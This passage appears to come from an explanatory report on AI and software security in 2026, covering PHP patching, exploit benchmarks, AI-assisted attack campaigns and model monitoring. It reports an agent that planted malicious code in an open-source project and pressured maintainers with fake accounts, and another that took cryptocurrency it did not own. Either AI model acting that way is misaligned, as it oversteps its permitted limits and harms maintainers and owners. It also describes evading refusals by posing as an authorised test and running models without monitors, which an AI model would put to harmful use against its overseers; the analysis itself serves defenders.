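Releasing the fix didn't protect everyone. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the new version. They could quickly check whether an application includes PHP if it came with a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of its components, but the vast majority of open-source applications don't come with one.

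Old versions of PHP were a bigger problem because the official patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which (about 15%) showed a version that PHP no longer supports. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. The Internet Archive, which ran some older versions, used Claude to write its own fixes and was back online within a day.

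On 21 October, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had not yet seen attackers use either flaw. Five days later, it added both to its list of flaws that attackers were using and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them, according to *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane* (Lake, 2026).

The repair was also incomplete. "Every place means if we miss one it's a problem," Dusch told Barnes in October. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November updates fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix.

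Another flaw became public two days after the October release, before PHP had a patch for it. The project recommended a settings change as a workaround. Dusch considered this flaw minor by comparison because it could be exploited only under very particular conditions. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported on 19 November that PHP was about to release the fix. Site owners had to rely on the workaround for almost four weeks.

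### Fixes that never reach a release

PHP released its October fixes for four supported versions at once, which many smaller projects don't manage. Developers usually repair a flaw first on the main branch, the copy of the code where they do their daily work. But most users run a release, a fixed snapshot made earlier, so someone has to copy the repair to each release the project still supports. This step is called backporting.

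Roi Nisimi of Orca Security uses the term "backport gap" for a security fix that is on the main branch but missing from the latest release. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says that scanning for such gaps has produced results "in the thousands", including serious vulnerabilities in popular projects. Some of the results may be harmless, because an older release may not contain the code that the fix corrects.

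Maintainers usually know that they have fixed a security flaw, and Nisimi found that the recorded change often names the related security advisory. Problems arise in backporting, which means applying the fix to older versions, because the work is mostly manual and only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects have a label that should trigger an automatic backport, but nobody applies it, or the automation doesn't work. Small teams tend to spend their time on features instead.

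A backport gap can be worse for users than an undiscovered bug. Attackers can see both the flaw and its fix in the public change history, while users who have installed the latest release believe they are up to date. Finding a backport gap is also easier than the variant analysis used to find the Ghostscript bug, because it only requires checking whether a known fix is missing from the release.

Maintainers can run the same check before each release. This doesn't require finding new bugs. The patch already exists, though someone still has to test that it works in the older code.

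## Weighing the gains to defenders against the gains to attackers

AI helped researchers find the PHP flaw two months before the first recorded attack on it, and in October AI helped Chainguard find the same flaw in one night. The same models can help both sides, so the balance depends largely on how quickly defenders get fixes installed and attackers build working exploits.

### What favours defenders

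Defenders can search their own software before attackers do. According to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*, the model turned up 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that nobody had known about, some of which had been in the code for as long as two decades. Mozilla fixed 423 security issues in April 2026, up from the previous record of 76 in March. It also planned to scan every new code change, which should catch some bugs before they reach users.

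Defenders also have the code and its tests, which helps a company with secret code much more than an open-source project. But open-source maintainers know what their program is supposed to do, which helps with logic errors, and they control the official version.

A more ambitious argument is that bugs are finite, so defenders who keep removing them will eventually leave attackers very few to exploit. Expert Insights' *Claude's Mythos Model Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that Mozilla had found no kind of vulnerability that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. If so, a thorough search with the model should leave human attackers with few bugs to find.

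Attackers with better models may still find many vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 found 22 in Firefox earlier that year, and Mythos Preview then found more than 12 times as many. When one model finds nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence about what the next will find. New features and bad patches also introduce bugs.

One patch can protect every user of a program, while an attacker has to break into each victim's system separately. Firefox is a best case for defenders, since a single release delivered fixes for the bugs Opus 4.6 found to hundreds of millions of people. The advantage is smaller when users install updates late, and AI agents have also reduced it because attacking victims one by one now takes much less work.

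### What favours attackers

Defenders have to fix nearly every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has 300 vulnerabilities, defenders remove 95% of them, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each of the 15 that remain. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{15} \approx 79\%$$

If defenders remove 99%, three remain and the chance falls to 27%. These figures are invented and probably too pessimistic. An attacker with a similar model will mostly find bugs that defenders have already fixed. Well-protected software also has several layers of defence. If the attacker needed a flaw in each of two layers, and three flaws remained in each, the chance would be about 7%.

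Exploits can also be much cruder than patches. A patch has to stop every harmful input without breaking anything else, and only 26% of the AI-written patches in the FLAWED study did both. A criminal with thousands of possible victims could still compromise many of them with an exploit that works 26% of the time. Reliability matters more against a well-guarded target, where the attacker may get only one attempt.

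Wrong guesses about vulnerabilities also burden defenders more than attackers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that anyone can cheaply prompt a model to find a supposed problem, while maintainers need much more time to handle the report. An attacker who guesses wrong loses a little computing time and tries another guess.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

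In March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues argued that defenders had the advantage because Opus 4.6 was far better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. They had asked the model to exploit the Firefox bugs it had found, in several hundred tests that cost about $4,000 in total. It succeeded twice, and only with some of the browser's defences removed. They warned that the gap probably wouldn't last long.

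It lasted about a month. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control 29 more times.

That experiment became the Firefox 147 test, one of three tests that now measure this skill. All three start from known flaws but count different things.

| Test | What counts as success | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Using a browser bug to read and copy a secret file | Partly removed |
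| ExploitGym | Running unauthorised code through a given flaw in an application, Chrome's JavaScript engine or Linux | Off in the main test |
| ExploitBench | Taking full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine, with credit for earlier steps | On |

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) includes the steps between a crash and full control because a model that can crash a program may still be far from able to take it over. The next table counts only complete exploits.

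| Model | Firefox 147 | ExploitGym, 898 flaws | ExploitBench, 41 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 15 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 | 157 | 18 |

GPT-5.5 did complete one ExploitBench exploit when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploitation. Some early comparisons hid this because they used tests on which both models already scored near the maximum.

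Newer models have come close to the maximum score on the Firefox test. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, Mythos 5 in 221 and Mythos 5.1 in 245. On ExploitBench, which is harder, Mythos 5.1 took full control in 222 of 410 runs.

Standard defences still stop most exploits. *ExploitGym* switched these defences back on for the flaws each model had already exploited. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and Opus 4.6's from 15 to 0.

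Exploits have also become fairly cheap. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per ExploitGym attempt, or roughly $260 per success counting failed attempts. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per ExploitBench run. Its score is based on three runs per flaw, which works out to about $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind.

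Finding and exploiting a new flaw is usually much harder than exploiting a known one. In the OSS-Fuzz test described earlier, Mythos 5.1 had to do both, and it redirected the program's execution on only 17 of about 830 targets. Many of the bugs it found may not have been exploitable. Finding and exploiting new flaws can be easier in small programs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Mythos Preview on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. The model found and exploited a flaw in every one, for a simulated theft of $35 million.

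GPT-5.6-Cyber had mixed results in OpenAI's August tests. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, but did worse than Sol on ExploitBench. That gap narrowed when the models had 600 turns instead of 300, so GPT-5.6-Cyber may just need more turns to finish.

Scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 13% of flaws in the original ExploitGym study, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 25.95% for the same model and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The test setup can apparently affect the score almost as much as the choice of model.

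GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a version from 20 more recent flaws. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the two percentages may count different things, but the drop suggests that 100% overstates what Astra can do with an unfamiliar flaw. Even so, Astra found two zero-days during the new test and used them in an exploit.

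### Black October

In October 2026, companies, government agencies and AI developers disclosed so many security incidents that experts began to call the month "Black October". According to Lake, some incidents involved people using AI tools to attack an organisation's defences at machine speed, while others came from ordinary human error. The PHP flaws were among the most significant disclosures.

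AI agents caused some of the incidents without any attacker. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Mythos 5 couldn't solve a challenge within the rules, so it tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project. It then used fake accounts to pressure the maintainers, who refused to accept the code. In another case, an OpenAI agent took cryptocurrency from a wallet it didn't own, although the coins were on a test network and had little value.

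A count of Black October incidents would therefore be a poor measure of how much AI helps criminals. First reports were also unreliable. Anthropic initially said that one of its models had bypassed a paywall on a Georgia state website, but the state later said Anthropic had confirmed that the model used a public data service.

Experts disagree about how much of this to blame on AI. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI makes old vulnerabilities easier to find and exploit, while defence has not sped up. Joseph Steinberg, a security consultant, thinks testing models on computers with no internet connection is an easy way to avoid many of the incidents involving AI agents. He wants the owners of an AI that hacks to be criminally responsible, and rejects the idea that the AI is an autonomous being.

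*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the clearest case of AI helping an attacker. Starting on 25 September, a hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites over several weeks. The agents breached about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere. The hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek and Claude Code models, or about $50 per breach.

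The campaign was cheap even though the agents failed at more than 90% of their targets. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told Forlini that this changes the economics of exploitation. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University attributes the growth in such attacks to models' better coding skills and their ability to use other software. But the $50 does not include what the hacker spent on preparation, and a breach can range from a defaced page to the theft of a whole customer database.

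### Ransomware with a person in charge

Other criminals supervise their agents closely. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) covers an operation linked to the ransomware groups INC and The Gentlemen. The security company SOCRadar examined files that the attackers had left exposed online. The files recorded 8,257 messages in 133 sessions. The attackers had targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

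A person wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, while AI models carried out the intrusions. The attackers got in mainly through known flaws in remote-access and server-management software. They then collected passwords and looked for financial, legal and personnel files, which they copied before moving towards ransomware.

Reused passwords helped the attackers most. At one victim, a single password worked for the remote-access system, the servers, the backups and the security management tools. The attackers had mixed results against security products that monitor computers for intrusions.

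When a model refused, the operator rewrote the request as an authorised security test. Fable's policy of ignoring claims of permission is meant to resist this trick.

Better bug-finding would have done little for these victims, because the attackers needed only known weaknesses. The criminals mostly used AI to do familiar work with less effort, which fits an August assessment by The Hacker News that AI has made attacks faster and larger but has not led to new or sophisticated techniques.

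### A beginner finds a flaw

In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) tested how much skill it still takes to find bugs. Otto, a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a flaw in six hours. The flaw was in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites use.

One of the models, Gemini Flash 3.8, helped choose the target by suggesting that Otto look for a popular, complex plugin that would have had less scrutiny than something like Linux. Otto then installed WPIDE and searched its code for terms the model supplied, at first without knowing what they meant.

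The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, which lets an attacker use a logged-in administrator's browser to make a change the administrator didn't intend. This is particularly dangerous in WPIDE because the plugin lets administrators write and run code on the server. CyberScoop calls the flaw critical, but it's harder to exploit than the PHP flaws, which didn't require tricking an administrator. Otto reported the WPIDE flaw to a third party, which confirmed it within 24 hours.

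Finding the flaw required much less expertise than it once would have, although a single success doesn't show how often beginners succeed. The plugin's developers could have run the same search in an afternoon. But searching one plugin protects only that plugin's users, and an attacker can choose among a huge number of plugins to find one whose developers haven't run such a search.

### Models that run without a monitor

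A probe works only if whoever runs the model attaches the probe to it. OpenAI can monitor GPT-5.6 Sol because it runs on servers that OpenAI controls. An attacker who downloads a model can run it without a probe and retrain it to refuse less. A company that hosts downloadable models for others could add its own probe, but attackers could switch to a host that doesn't use one.

The value of monitoring therefore depends on how far downloadable models trail those developers keep on their own servers. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws with its filters off. With OpenAI's normal filters on, it made no progress towards an exploit, and the filters stopped 88% of attempts before the model had used any tools. GLM-5.1, a downloadable Chinese model that an attacker could have used instead, exploited four flaws, none of them with standard defences on. So in that test the filters denied attackers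 nearly all of GPT-5.5's advantage over GLM-5.1, although the researchers didn't try to disguise their requests.

Downloadable models trail by less when they only have to trigger a bug. ExploitBench gives every model the patch, so the middle column below measures how well a model can work backwards from the patch to a crash or another visible fault. The last column counts the bugs for which the model gained some control over the engine's memory, an early step towards an exploit.

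| Model | Flaws triggered, of 41 | Some control over memory |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 (downloadable) | 13 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 (downloadable) | 16 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (downloadable) | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 |

Triggering a flaw when you already have the patch is much easier than finding a new one, so these figures are only a rough guide to bug-finding. In Anthropic's June review, Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5, but so did the older Opus 4.8. Downloadable models are probably good enough to find many easier bugs, but further behind on hard ones.

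The benchmark figures also date from May, and Chinese companies have since released stronger models. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. Once people can download such a model, blocking the same skills on Fable or Sol will protect much less.

Some people want governments to restrict downloadable models for this reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said restrictions may be needed. Others argue that these models help defenders more than attackers. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the company first tried a closed model, but the model's safeguards blocked its requests. It then used GLM 5.2, a downloadable model, to help fend off the attack. That is a good argument for giving defenders a model that won't refuse in an emergency. Trusted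 access could meet the same need, but only for defenders who had arranged it beforehand.

Some criminals still use AI models that can be monitored. The hacker who attacked 1,200 websites paid for Claude Code as well as DeepSeek, and the ransomware affiliates used commercial models through an online service. Apparently these attackers found other companies' servers more convenient than running everything themselves. Such use leaves records that investigators can search, although monitoring did not prevent the roughly 100 breaches.

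### Hours to exploit, weeks to update

Attackers don't need to discover a flaw if a patch has already revealed it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test of Mythos on flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Mythos produced its first proof of concept for a flaw in the core of Windows within 31 minutes. It used 18 of 21 Windows flaws to crash the system and built eight exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It also built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches.

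Real-world attackers may take longer, because they also have to find victims and get past other defences. The US government listed the PHP flaws as exploited five days after the patch came out, though an attempt had come before it. One case doesn't establish a typical delay, but it suggests that waiting weeks to update is too slow for a serious flaw.

Defenders have not sped up nearly as much. The PHP team took 71 days after the first report to prepare its fix, and many sites still ran unsupported versions afterwards. One of the flaws that the ransomware affiliates exploited has a catalogue number from 2024. According to Axios, most attacks use known vulnerabilities that companies haven't patched.

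A simple model shows why slow updates matter so much. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable computers install a patch every $h$ days, and attackers have a working exploit $T$ days after the patch comes out. The average time that a computer is exposed to the exploit, counting those already updated as zero, is

$$\frac{h}{\ln 2}\,2^{-T/h}$$

The update times in this table are invented, but 5.7 hours is the slowest Windows exploit in Anthropic's test.

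| Time for half the remaining computers to update | Time to a working exploit | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 22 days |
| 30 days | 5.7 hours | 43 days |
| 7 days | 5.7 hours | 10 days |

Faster exploits double the exposure in this example, but faster updates more than offset the increase. Once attackers need only a few hours to develop an exploit, further speedups add little exposure. Going from 5.7 hours to zero would add less than six hours of exposure, while cutting the update time from 30 days to 7 removes about 33 days.

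The balance therefore varies a good deal between kinds of software. Defenders probably gain more in a project like Firefox, which has security staff, early access to strong models and a way to deliver fixes to a very large number of users. Attackers probably gain more against old servers that need manual updates, because they can now turn a public patch into an exploit the same day.

Yang thinks the attackers' advantage may be temporary, and suggests that an AI running alongside a website could install urgent patches without interrupting the site. This would help neglected servers most, if their owners set it up. The AI would also need a reliable way to undo a bad update, since a patch that breaks a hospital's systems can do as much damage as an attack.
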